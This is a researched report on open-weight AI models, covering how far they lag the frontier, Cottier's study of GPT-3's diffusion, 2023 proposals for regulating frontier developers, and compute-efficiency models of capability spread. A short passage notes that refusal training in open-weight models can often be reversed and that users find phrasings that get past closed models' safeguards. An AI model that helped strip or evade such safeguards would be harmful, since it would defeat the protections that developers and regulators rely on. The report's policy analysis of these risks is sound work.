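# Open-weight AI models and the frontier: the lag expected in 2022 and 2023, the lag measured since, and the policy proposals it affected

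## What open-weight models are and how their lag is measured

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, the developer runs large amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. Anyone with the finished file and computers large enough to load it can run the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can use a *closed model*, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude models, only through its developer's interface or an approved host. The *frontier* is the highest capability that any publicly known model has reached at a given date.

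In 2022 and 2023, many proposals for governing advanced AI focused on the few companies that had closed models near the frontier. A government that could license those companies, inspect them or persuade them to hold back a dangerous model could control the technology as a whole, provided that comparable open-weight models came late, stayed weaker or appeared only with those companies' consent. This report covers how far behind people expected open-weight models to be, how far behind they were, and which proposals the difference weakened. The actual lag is hard to measure. Two estimates published a few months apart, in late 2025 and early 2026, put it at three months and at about a year, although both use the same index.

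### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) identified five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. More people can access them, and users can customise them more deeply and run them on their own hardware. The developer can neither withdraw them nor monitor their use.

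The most obvious benefit of open-weight models is that users can run them on their own machines. A hospital, for example, can use one without sending patient files to an outside company. Local use also prevents the developer from seeing when someone misuses the model.

In the *Background* chapter of its 2024 report on open weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) described ways to modify a model. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of new examples, can teach a model a language that its developer neglected. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision, pruning removes some of them, and merging combines several models into one. These techniques typically take much less skill, money and computing than training a model from scratch.

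The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse harmful requests. The developer also runs the model on its own servers, where it can monitor use, filter inputs and outputs, and ban accounts. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot apply these server-side protections to every copy, and users can often reverse the refusal training easily. Users also find phrasings that get past a closed model's safeguards, but its developer can then fix the weakness. The most promising countermeasure for open weights is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), this can resist hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added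 after training, though it may weaken some useful capabilities.

Release is also irreversible. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, can take a file down, which stops many casual users from getting it but doesn't affect copies already downloaded. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central host that could be asked to remove it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes open-weight release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but nobody can withdraw a model once it is open. The framework is a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, so a leading open-weight developer is describing its own product. Much of the policy argument is about timing because a government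 can delay a release but cannot undo one.

Not everyone can run the largest open-weight models. To prepare its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had to run that open-weight model on rented data-centre processors. Tse and colleagues infer that the danger of the very largest open-weight models being repurposed comes mainly from well-resourced actors. However, that protection does not last long. The research group Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

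Many people call all such models "open source", but most are not. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition for software, approved a definition for AI in October 2024. OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* says this definition requires the developer to provide the weights, the code used to build and train the system, the code that made the dataset, and either the training data or enough detail to reproduce it. Meta's Llama models do not qualify because Meta restricts their use by licence and withholds the training code. The missing parts matter little for questions of control, because a person needs only the weights to run a model or strip out its refusals, and a licence does not stop somebody who is willing to ignore it. "Open-weight" is therefore the more useful term here, since it describes only whether the weights are available.

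The *marginal risk* of a release is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. NTIA counted open-weight models already in circulation as part of the baseline, because restricting a future model achieves little if an equivalent is already on thousands of hard drives. On that basis, its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government in 2024 against restricting open weights at that time. But every release raises the baseline for the next one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of increments, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large increase in total risk.

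### Training is expensive and running is cheap

Developers and regulators measure the size of a training run by its *training compute*, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train the model. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips perform.

As a rough rule, running a model takes two operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it reads or writes. Training takes six, because the computation must also run backwards through the model to find how each weight should change. Epoch AI lists the training compute of Llama 2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model that Meta released in July 2023, as 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing by 6 × 70 billion gives about two trillion tokens of training text. An answer of a thousand tokens takes 2 × 70 billion × 1,000 operations, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴, so the training run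 used as much computation as nearly six billion such answers. Newer models that reason at length before answering use many more tokens per answer, which makes the ratio smaller but still very large.

Developing a model also costs far more money than running it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. When AISI tested models on a long simulated cyberattack, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others need to pay only to run the model.

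A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Few organisations can afford a very large training run, so the rule affects few of them. But compute is an imperfect measure of capability, because later developers get more capability from the same amount of compute. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight model GLM-4.7 of December 2025 scores about the same as Anthropic's closed Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, with less than a seventh of the estimated training compute.

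### Lag in months and gap in points

There are two ways to measure how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. The *lag* is the number of months between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. The *capability gap* is the difference in score between the best closed and best open-weight models on a given date. The two can move in opposite directions, though people often treat them as interchangeable.

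Suppose that on 1 January the best closed model scores 100 on a test and the best open-weight model scores 90, a score that closed models first reached exactly a year before. Then three new models come out.

| Date | New model | Best closed score | Best open-weight score | Capability gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | none | 100 | 90 | 10 points | 12 months |
| 1 March | closed model A, scoring 110 | 110 | 90 | 20 points | 14 months |
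| 1 August | closed model B, scoring 140 | 140 | 90 | 50 points | 19 months |
| 1 September | open-weight model C, scoring 110 | 140 | 110 | 30 points | 6 months |

Between January and September, the gap tripled from 10 points to 30, while the lag halved from twelve months to six. The gap grew because closed models took a big jump in August, and the lag shrank because the new open-weight model matched a level that closed models had reached only in March. Open models were therefore falling behind in points but catching up in time.

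Real data can show a similar pattern. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored level with a closed model only 3.4 months older on a composite index from the firm Artificial Analysis, while the best closed model at the time scored nine points higher.

The lag matters most for proposals that aim to gain time. AISI treats it as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed systems can fix weaknesses before similar capability becomes available without safeguards. The capability gap instead measures how much of an advantage users of the best closed model have today.

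### Choices that move the estimate

The choice of tests has the largest known effect on the measured lag. DeepSeek's own published results for V4 Pro suggested that the model was about as capable as closed models two months older. When CAISI (2026) evaluated it on a set of tests fixed in advance, it resembled GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. Some of CAISI's tests were *private benchmarks*, whose questions are unpublished, so developers cannot train on or tune to them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks by the team that runs one of them, WeirdML, found the same pattern, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

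Open-weight models probably lag further on private tests mostly because their developers tune harder to public ones. Testing conditions can also contribute. People who run private tests on Chinese models often use third-party hosts to keep the questions from leaking, and a badly configured host makes a model look worse than it is. This cannot explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran the model itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores as a check. Contamination can also favour closed models. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, which may have inflated the measured lag there.

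The measured lag also depends on the subject tested. By CAISI's measurements, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from December 2025 overall but one from February 2026 on cyber tasks.

The measured lag also depends on whether a tie counts as catching up. Epoch AI put the average lag for January to May 2026 at four months on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Because each score on the index is uncertain, Epoch AI resampled the underlying results many times and treated an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This standard is generous, and requiring the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher would have raised the average to six months.

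AI companies sometimes withhold their strongest systems from the public, and an estimate that leaves these out will understate how far open-weight models are behind the frontier. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, CAISI recorded 21 points for GLM-5.2 and 41 for GPT-5.5, the best generally available closed model in its comparison. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations, scored 57. Including it widens the capability gap from about 19 points to 36. Mythos Preview belongs to the frontier as defined above because its existence was public, but no estimate can include a model that nobody outside its company knows about.

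The measured lag also depends on which release dates are used. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and opened general access to developers in April 2025, so the choice between those dates changes a lag measured against o3 by almost four months. An open-weight model can also have two release dates. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for 27 July, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

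A less obvious choice is the date from which to count the lag. In the invented case, open-weight model C equalled closed model A six months after A came out, so counting from A's release gives a lag of six months. But A remained the best closed model until 1 August, and counting from then gives a lag of only one month. Epoch AI says it counts in the second way, from the last day on which the best model was not significantly better than the open-weight one. This probably helps to explain why its figures tend to be low. Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months in October 2025, while a chart caption in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using the same index, gives approximately one year.

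All of these figures give the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models match, so they exclude any closed model that no open-weight model has matched yet. The time open-weight models will take to reach *today's* frontier will differ from these figures if progress on either side speeds up or stalls. AISI cautioned in July 2026 that its estimate of four to seven months did not predict whether open-weight developers would reproduce the latest jump in closed models' cyber capabilities. Anyone writing policy in 2022 or 2023 needed to know how long open-weight models would take to catch up, and had to guess from a very short record that began with attempts to copy GPT-3.

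## GPT-3 and its first open copies, 2020 to 2022

In late May 2020, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Given a few examples in the prompt, GPT-3 could do tasks it had not been specifically trained for, such as translating or unscrambling words. OpenAI sold access to the model through an API but did not release the weights, so anyone who wanted the weights of a comparable model had to train their own.

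Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) was an early systematic attempt to measure how long it took others to match GPT-3. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the research, mostly between April and August 2022, and consulted about 30 people, more than half of whom had worked on large language models. He found that a better model existed seven months after GPT-3, and that outside researchers could get the weights of an equally good one after 23 months. Writers on regulation used these figures in 2023. The seven-month estimate has held up, but the 23-month estimate was probably too short.

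### What counted as a copy

Cottier's *Background for Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022) defdefines a "GPT-3-like" model as one that learned to predict the next piece of a text, uses its whole network for every prediction, and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. That is about a third of the compute used to train GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The model also needed enough training data to roughly follow the known *scaling laws*, formulas that predict how a language model improves with more parameters, data and compute. Cottier called compute a flawed proxy for capability because a developer can waste any amount of it, and he also compared test results where he could.

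Thirteen models met the definition by September 2022, including GPT-3. Cottier studied nine models in detail, seven of which met the definition. The other two were PanGu-alpha, from Huawei and several Chinese partners, and GPT-NeoX-20B, from the volunteer research collective EleutherAI. He included them because they looked like failed attempts at a GPT-3-like model.

He distinguished four routes by which a model can spread:

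- **Open publication:** the developer releases the model or permits its release.
- **Replication:** another group trains the same design from scratch and gets scores within 2% of the original's.
- **Incremental research:** another group changes the method slightly and gets a comparable or better model.
- **Multiple discovery:** two groups reach the same result independently.

He left out leaks and theft because he knew of no cases involving these models.

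Before May 2022, GPT-3-like models spread almost entirely through incremental research. Companies in the United States, Britain, China, South Korea and Israel had trained nine such models, and none had made the weights widely available. Much of the delay in open weights therefore came from developers' decisions not to publish, and that kind of delay can end as soon as one capable developer decides to publish.

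### Seven months, and 23 or more

The better model was Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from Google's sister company DeepMind. It beat the previous best results on 100 tasks, 81% of those tested. DeepMind had started scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared, which partly explains how it built Gopher so quickly.

The seven months end when Gopher finished training in December 2020, while the 23 months end at a public announcement. DeepMind didn't publish Gopher until December 2021, and never released the weights. If both periods are counted to publication, Gopher's is about 18 months, so the open copy came only about five months after the public learned of a better closed model.

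Meta built OPT-175B as an explicit replication of GPT-3 and announced it in early May 2022. Two other candidates for an open copy followed within about three months.

| Model | Developer | Date | Full months after GPT-3 | Who could get the weights | Capability compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 (trained) | 7 | Nobody outside the company | Better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 23 | Researchers who applied | First judged equal, later worse |
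| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 25 | Anyone | Worse |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | August 2022 | 26 | Unclear | Probably better |

OPT-175B only just qualified as equal to GPT-3. Its accuracy across 14 benchmarks averaged about 2% below GPT-3's, which was exactly Cottier's limit. He said the limit was somewhat arbitrary, and he had chosen it partly because Meta's own paper called the two models "comparable". He was 90% confident that the true shortfall was between one and five percentage points, so it could easily have exceeded his limit.

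Readers objected that OPT-175B was notably worse than GPT-3 at useful tasks. In January 2023, Cottier added a note accepting that both OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely significantly worse overall. He also told a reader that he would probably not class OPT-175B as a successful replication if he started again.

Meta also restricted access to OPT-175B, giving the weights to researchers who applied and had relevant publications. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people (90% interval: 200 to 3,000) would be eligible. BLOOM was the first of these models that anyone could download. It came from BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers that the company Hugging Face and two French state research bodies helped to start. French agencies contributed computing time worth about $3.4 million.

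GLM-130B has the best claim to be the first open model to equal GPT-3. Its developers reported that it beat GPT-3 on three tests, by about one, four and nine percentage points. Cottier suspected that they had picked favourable tests but still guessed, after about two hours of checking, that GLM-130B was the better model. He wrote in one passage of his study that anyone could download the weights and in another that users needed approval. In October 2022 he found only an application form. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, paid for the model's computing.

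The lag for GPT-3 was 26 months if GLM-130B counts as open, and longer if it doesn't. As of 15 November 2022, more than 29 months after GPT-3, Cottier was 90% confident that no immediately downloadable model was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. This doesn't show that the lag exceeded 29 months, since a model could have equalled GPT-3 without being uncontroversially better, but it does show that the length of the lag was still unsettled.

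In April 2022, Google published PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Cottier considered clearly much better than GPT-3. Even a perfect copy of GPT-3 released the next month would have been well behind the best closed model.

### What a copy cost

Cottier's estimates of what each project needed are rough, and the intervals show how rough.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
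| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta's final training run cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's, mainly because Meta used better chips. OpenAI had used Nvidia's V100, which has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. Meta used the A100, which cost about the same to rent but has a peak speed of 312 trillion. Meta also reported running its chips at 47% of peak speed, compared with 21% for GPT-3. Together, these two improvements gave Meta about 5.6 times as much useful computation per chip-hour.

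A second saving arrived too late for OPT-175B. In March 2022, DeepMind published a new scaling law with its Chinchilla model. The law predicts a model's *loss*, a measure of its error in predicting text, from the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

The first term is error that scaling cannot remove. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the second term is about 0.06 and the third about 0.25, so most of the removable error came from too little training data. A model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens has terms of about 0.14 and 0.17, which add up to the same total. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training it takes 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what GPT-3 took.

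Cottier estimated that such a run would cost about $960,000 on rented hardware ($380,000 to $2.6 million). Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal performance on particular tasks, but the estimate suggests that the price of a GPT-3 equivalent had fallen more than tenfold in two years.

Cottier thought compute was still the main barrier. For an average project, it cost about 16 times as much as salaries (3 to 81 times) and about 31 times as much as collecting the raw training text (7 to 97 times). EleutherAI had set out to replicate GPT-3 but stopped at a much smaller model because it couldn't get enough processors, even though a cloud company was lending it processors for free. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a machine-learning company with more than $10 million in capital, working alone or with a university or state body.

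Expertise was the second obstacle, because large training runs spread the work over many chips and often fail in ways that take experience to diagnose. Money could partly substitute for experience. Cottier estimated that with a compute budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven labs had the skill and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With about $10 million, a team could afford more failures and would need only about four people with two years of relevant experience between them.

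Google and DeepMind already had the chips and the engineers. According to Cottier, they did not know that models like GPT-3 were so useful or that scaling them up worked so predictably. His best guess was that GPT-3's release sped up their work by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. OpenAI's refusal to release the weights did little to slow these rivals, because they could learn most of what they needed from the published results.

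### Why Cottier preferred to act on development

Cottier compared the cost of building a GPT-3-like model with the cost of using one. With BLOOM's weights and rented processors, a user could generate 150 million English words a day for $240. OpenAI charged about $4,000 for the same amount from GPT-3. For the largest deployment he thought worthwhile, such as a huge disinformation campaign or a coding assistant for a million programmers, he estimated a compute cost of $2.6 million ($950,000 to $6.2 million), or 20% of the cost of developing the model (10% to 68%). He concluded that people who wanted to limit the spread of dangerous models should concentrate on development, which fewer groups could afford.

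In February 2023 he withdrew the cost comparison because newer evidence had persuaded him that the most commercially successful models use much more compute in deployment than in development. At Facebook, for example, running models took about 70% of the power capacity for AI, and training took 20%. He kept the conclusion, now arguing that a developer must pay for a whole training run before getting anything useful, while a user can start small and expand.

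This second argument is stronger than the first. Most people who might misuse a model don't need to serve millions of customers, so the relevant cost is that of a small deployment, which was already low. Cottier estimated that 5,000 people could run BLOOM on their own, with a range of 100 to 45,000. One reader thought this estimate was far too low, having got a similarly large model running in about five hours for $10.

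However, although the high cost of training kept the number of developers small, it limited access only while all of them kept their weights private. Rethink Priorities' study found that GPT-3-like models spread slowly both because training was very expensive and because developers didn't publish the weights. Meta and the backers of BLOOM then spent millions of dollars so that other people could have the weights.

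Cottier's advice was mostly about publication. He wanted leading labs to discuss privately how to avoid disclosing key algorithmic insights, to stop releasing large new datasets, and to spend more on security. He considered algorithmic insights potentially more harmful to publish than trained models. He thought compute deserved the most attention of any input to AI, because he expected it to remain essential and found it the easiest to govern, but he left specific measures to earlier work. He was tentative about all of this. He thought his publication proposals were probably worth carrying out but needed more study first. He estimated a 20% chance (1% to 50%) that private talks would keep even one insight as important as the Chinchilla scaling law unpublished each year.

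### What one model generation can support

The study measured the lag for only one model, GPT-3, which was unusual in several ways. Cottier estimated that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier (5 to 17 months) than the trend in training compute implied, so other developers started unprepared. Some of the delay also came from work that the field had to do only once. The teams behind OPT-175B and BLOOM relied on Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, free software for training across many chips, which later teams could use from the start.

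Image generators spread faster. When a reader pointed out that small companies had quickly matched OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Cottier replied that Stable Diffusion, one of the rival models, took about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute and was trained on better chips. He roughly estimated that it was 36 times cheaper to train. This supports his view that compute was the main barrier, but it means the 23-month lag can't be applied to a model with different costs.

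Cottier expected models at GPT-3's level to spread faster as hardware and methods improved, and guessed that about 20 more groups would build one by August 2024. He expected new frontier models to be at least as hard to replicate as GPT-3 had been, and did not predict that the two-year lag would stay constant. He was 70% confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less, and expected theft to become more tempting as models improved. He said his probabilities for the broader claims would shift by about 20 percentage points on average if his cases turned out not to generalise.

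Pilz, Heim and Brown later described the two opposing trends in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2025). As computation gets cheaper and training methods improve, more groups can afford to reach a given level of performance. The same improvements let the biggest spenders reach higher levels than before, so they may keep their lead even while older capabilities spread. The length of that lead depends on how fast the leaders' spending grows and on whether any group close behind them publishes its weights.

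## The 2023 case for regulating a few frontier developers

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Over the next four months, researchers, companies and the US government proposed several ways to control advanced AI through the handful of companies that could build it. The proposals differed a good deal, but the general case for them has five premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities will appear first in the models that cost the most to train.
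2. Only a few developers can pay for such models.
3. Those developers keep their weights closed, or governments can make them do so.
4. Everyone else will take long enough to catch up that society can prepare.
5. The few developers are within reach of regulators.

If all five premises are true, a government can supervise the most dangerous models by supervising a few companies, and it has some time to prepare before anyone else has a comparable model. Open-weight releases mainly threaten the premises about closed weights and late copies, since one developer near the frontier can make both false by publishing its model's weights.

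Few people endorsed all five. The main policy paper of 2023 treated rapid copying as a reason to regulate. The most confident forecasts of a widening gap came from a public talk and a later essay about security.

### Pauses, licences and voluntary commitments

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter on AI. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. A six-month pause needed only a short lag and could work even if copies of frontier models arrived after a year, as long as every developer able to surpass GPT-4 took part.

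On 16 May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency license any AI project above a certain scale of capability and withdraw the licence from developers who broke its safety standards. Six days later, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that they expected the world eventually to need an international authority, similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities, for any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. The authority would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licence.

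OpenAI's leaders wrote that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year and that the number of groups building it is rising rapidly. They argued that stopping it would therefore require something like global surveillance, so it was better to build it carefully. But the same trend is a problem for their own proposal, because an authority that starts by inspecting a few companies would have to inspect more each year or raise its threshold and leave increasingly powerful models uninspected.

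On 21 July, seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House to test new models before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased weights from theft. The main commitments covered models more powerful than any already on the market. Each company could still choose whether to publish its weights. One of the seven, Meta, had published the weights of Llama 2 three days earlier, so the White House cannot have assumed that all the leading developers would keep their weights private.

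### What *Frontier AI Regulation* said about copying

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made the case in the most detail in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). The 24 contributors worked at universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and did not all endorse every claim. They used "frontier AI" to mean highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. No existing model seemed to have such capabilities, but they thought regulators should assume that the next generation might.

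They wanted governments to develop safety standards, require developers to report what they were building, and enforce compliance. The strictest option was to require a licence to deploy such a model widely, and possibly another to train it. They thought licensing would be excessive for the models of 2023, and would become justified only if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate.

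Anderljung and colleagues proposed licensing a few companies, but expected others to stay fairly close behind them. They named proliferation as one of three core problems, along with capabilities that appear unexpectedly and safeguards that fail after deployment. They warned that dangerous capabilities "could quickly become accessible to unregulable actors like criminals and adversary governments". Even when a developer offered a model only through an API, others commonly reproduced or improved on its results within one to two years.

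Their examples, which they said were not necessarily typical, cover several ways for a model to spread:

| Original model | What followed | Time | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (images of faces) | Public use of the same model | Immediate | Nvidia published it |
| LLaMA (language) | Copies on several websites | About 1 week | Users with permission leaked the weights |
| ChatGPT (language) | Alpaca | About 3 months | Stanford researchers trained LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model |
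| GPT-3 (language) | Gopher | About 7 months | DeepMind trained a better model |
| AlphaFold 2 (protein structures) | OpenFold | About 2 years | Researchers rebuilt and published it |

These times do not all measure the lag of open-weight models. Anderljung and colleagues used "reproduction" to mean that another developer had reached at least the same performance, whether or not it published anything. DeepMind never released Gopher's weights, and the first open model to equal GPT-3 took at least 26 months. Anderljung and colleagues also noted research suggesting that Alpaca's method does not produce a model as capable as the original. "One to two years" is therefore best read as the time until a second developer has the capability, and that developer may not release its weights.

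The paper lists the premise that only a few developers can pay as an uncertainty. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that their regulatory system partly relied on highly capable models continuing to require large resources, and asked for more scrutiny of this assumption. If millions of people could build such models, they thought, governments might do better to regulate how people use them and defend against dangerous uses.

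They also observed that open release of advanced models was common and usually unregulated, and they considered it a potential public good. They wanted to delay the release of the most dangerous models, much as security researchers who find a software flaw wait for the company to fix it before publishing. For a model of uncertain risk, their sample rules would limit the transfer of its weights to high-risk parties and require close monitoring for a period such as 12 months. Regulators could then lift the restrictions if no clear evidence of severe risk had emerged.

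Others wanted firmer limits on publication. Anderljung and colleagues quoted Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, who wanted the government to be able to stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability.

They also saw that a compute threshold would weaken over time, because a growing number of dangerous models would fall below it as algorithms improved. They discussed regulating any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which was probably more than any developer had used by then, and suggested that the threshold could fall by a formula linked to test results. Someone could also download an open-weight model trained with just under the threshold amount and train it past that point. To prevent this, they considered minimal rules for publishing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount.

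The 2023 argument for early regulation gets stronger as the lag gets shorter. If others will reproduce a dangerous capability within a year or two, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards, the government has to act before release and perhaps during training. But a shorter lag also makes the policy harder to carry out, because regulators must reach more developers sooner, and some may be foreign.

Anderljung and colleagues were also uncertain whether companies would move abroad. They suggested applying the rules to any model that people in a country can use, reasoning that developers would comply to keep their customers. This could work well for a company that sells access. It gives much less control over a foreign company that publishes its weights, because people can share copies even if the company does no business in the country.

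### Sutskever and Aschenbrenner expected the gap to grow

In June 2023, Altman and Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, took questions at Tel Aviv University. A man who had been installing a 13-billion-parameter open model asked whether such models could match GPT-4. According to Analytics India Magazine's *When Sam Altman was Stumped*, Sutskever replied that there would always be a gap between open and private models, and that it might be growing. He said each new model took more effort, engineering and research, so he expected open models to come less from small groups and more from large firms.

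A fuller record, in Longport's *OpenAI founder and chief scientist share the stage* (2023), shows that Sutskever also thought an open copy of GPT-4 might appear eventually, but that large companies would have more powerful models by then. This is compatible with a constant lag. The capability gap can grow while the lag stays the same if the frontier advances more each year than it did the year before. He did not say there how many months an open copy would take, which a regulator needs to know.

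In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), Sutskever accepted that open models prevent power from concentrating in the hands of those who build AI, but he said it would be irresponsible to publish the powerful models of the future. His argument explains OpenAI's policy, though other developers were free to disagree.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more definite forecast in 2024. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that open models were good because developers had published nearly all their methods until a couple of years earlier. The leading labs had since stopped publishing, and he thought nearly all algorithmic progress was happening inside them. He therefore expected "far more divergence ahead" between labs, between countries, and between closed and open models.

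Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithms were becoming roughly three times more efficient each year. He thought secret methods could give American laboratories an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times more compute. At that rate, outsiders would need about two to four years to gain that much efficiency by themselves.

However, Aschenbrenner's forecast depended on the laboratories keeping their secrets, which he did not expect them to do. He wrote that without much better security they would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. The chapter argues for a security programme, partly to protect the large lead he forecast. His forecast is hard to score because, if open models stay close to the frontier, that could mean either that he overrated secrecy or that he was right about the leaks.

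*It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, an essay criticising AI forecasts that leave out open models, objected that the divergence was not happening, citing an Epoch AI estimate that open models were only about a year behind. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, replied in the comments that a year would be enough to make open models irrelevant once AI systems were rapidly speeding up AI research. He thought much stronger systems could by then detect and stop terrorists who used the older ones. The essay's writer found this hard to accept, because the scenario's models of early 2028 are terrifying and a one-year lag would give the public equivalent models in early 2029. The disagreement is mostly about whether better AI gives defenders enough of an advantage, which measuring the lag cannot settle.

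### Why leaders can stay ahead while their old models get cheap

The best contemporary account of the mechanism is *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, which first appeared in November 2023. In this model, a developer invests *i* dollars, which buy *b* operations of training compute, which produce a model with performance *p*:

*b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) and *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

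The function *f*ₕ describes how much computation a dollar buys, and *f*ₐ describes how well the training method turns computation into performance. Both improve over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown cite estimates that AI chips' computation per dollar doubled about every two years, and that the computation needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

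Pilz, Heim and Brown use *access effect* to mean the fall in the price of a given level of performance, and *performance effect* to mean the improvement in the model that a given budget can buy.

For example, suppose no developer can yet afford a model with some dangerous capability. After the first round of improvements, only the largest spender can. After the next round, a company with a moderate budget can too, and eventually an individual can. By then the largest spender has a better model.

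Many commercial purposes require a better model than competitors have, but building a biological weapon may only require one above some fixed level of ability. An attacker with such a model has that capability however far ahead the leading developer is. The leader's stronger model helps only if it can be used for defence, and Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that in biotechnology the attacker may have a large advantage.

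They concluded that supervising the largest spenders would address the most severe risks "at least for a time". They wanted governments to build defences after a dangerous capability was discovered and before it spread. They were more doubtful about pauses, which they thought would probably work only while few developers had the capability.

In the basic model, developers can use only what they train themselves. Pilz, Heim and Brown then relaxed this assumption, pointing to Llama 2. When a large spender publishes its weights, everyone else gets the capability immediately instead of waiting for costs to fall.

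### A rough formula for the lag

The following formula is this report's own illustration and does not come from any of the sources. It gives the time a follower needs to match a leader's model if the follower has less compute:

lag in years = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*)

*R* is the leader's compute advantage, and *g* is the factor by which training becomes more efficient each year. If the leader trains a model with compute *C*, then after *t* years the same performance takes only *C*/*gᵗ*. A follower with a budget of *C*/*R* can match the model when *gᵗ* = *R*, and solving for *t* gives the formula.

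*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly gain at a factor of about six. The table also shows the results for Aschenbrenner's estimate of half an order of magnitude and for the image-recognition rate available in 2023.

| Leader's compute advantage (*R*) | *g* = 2.5 (image recognition) | *g* = 3.2 (Aschenbrenner) | *g* = 6 (Ho and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
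| 100 times | 60 months | 48 months | 31 months |
| 10 times | 30 months | 24 months | 15 months |
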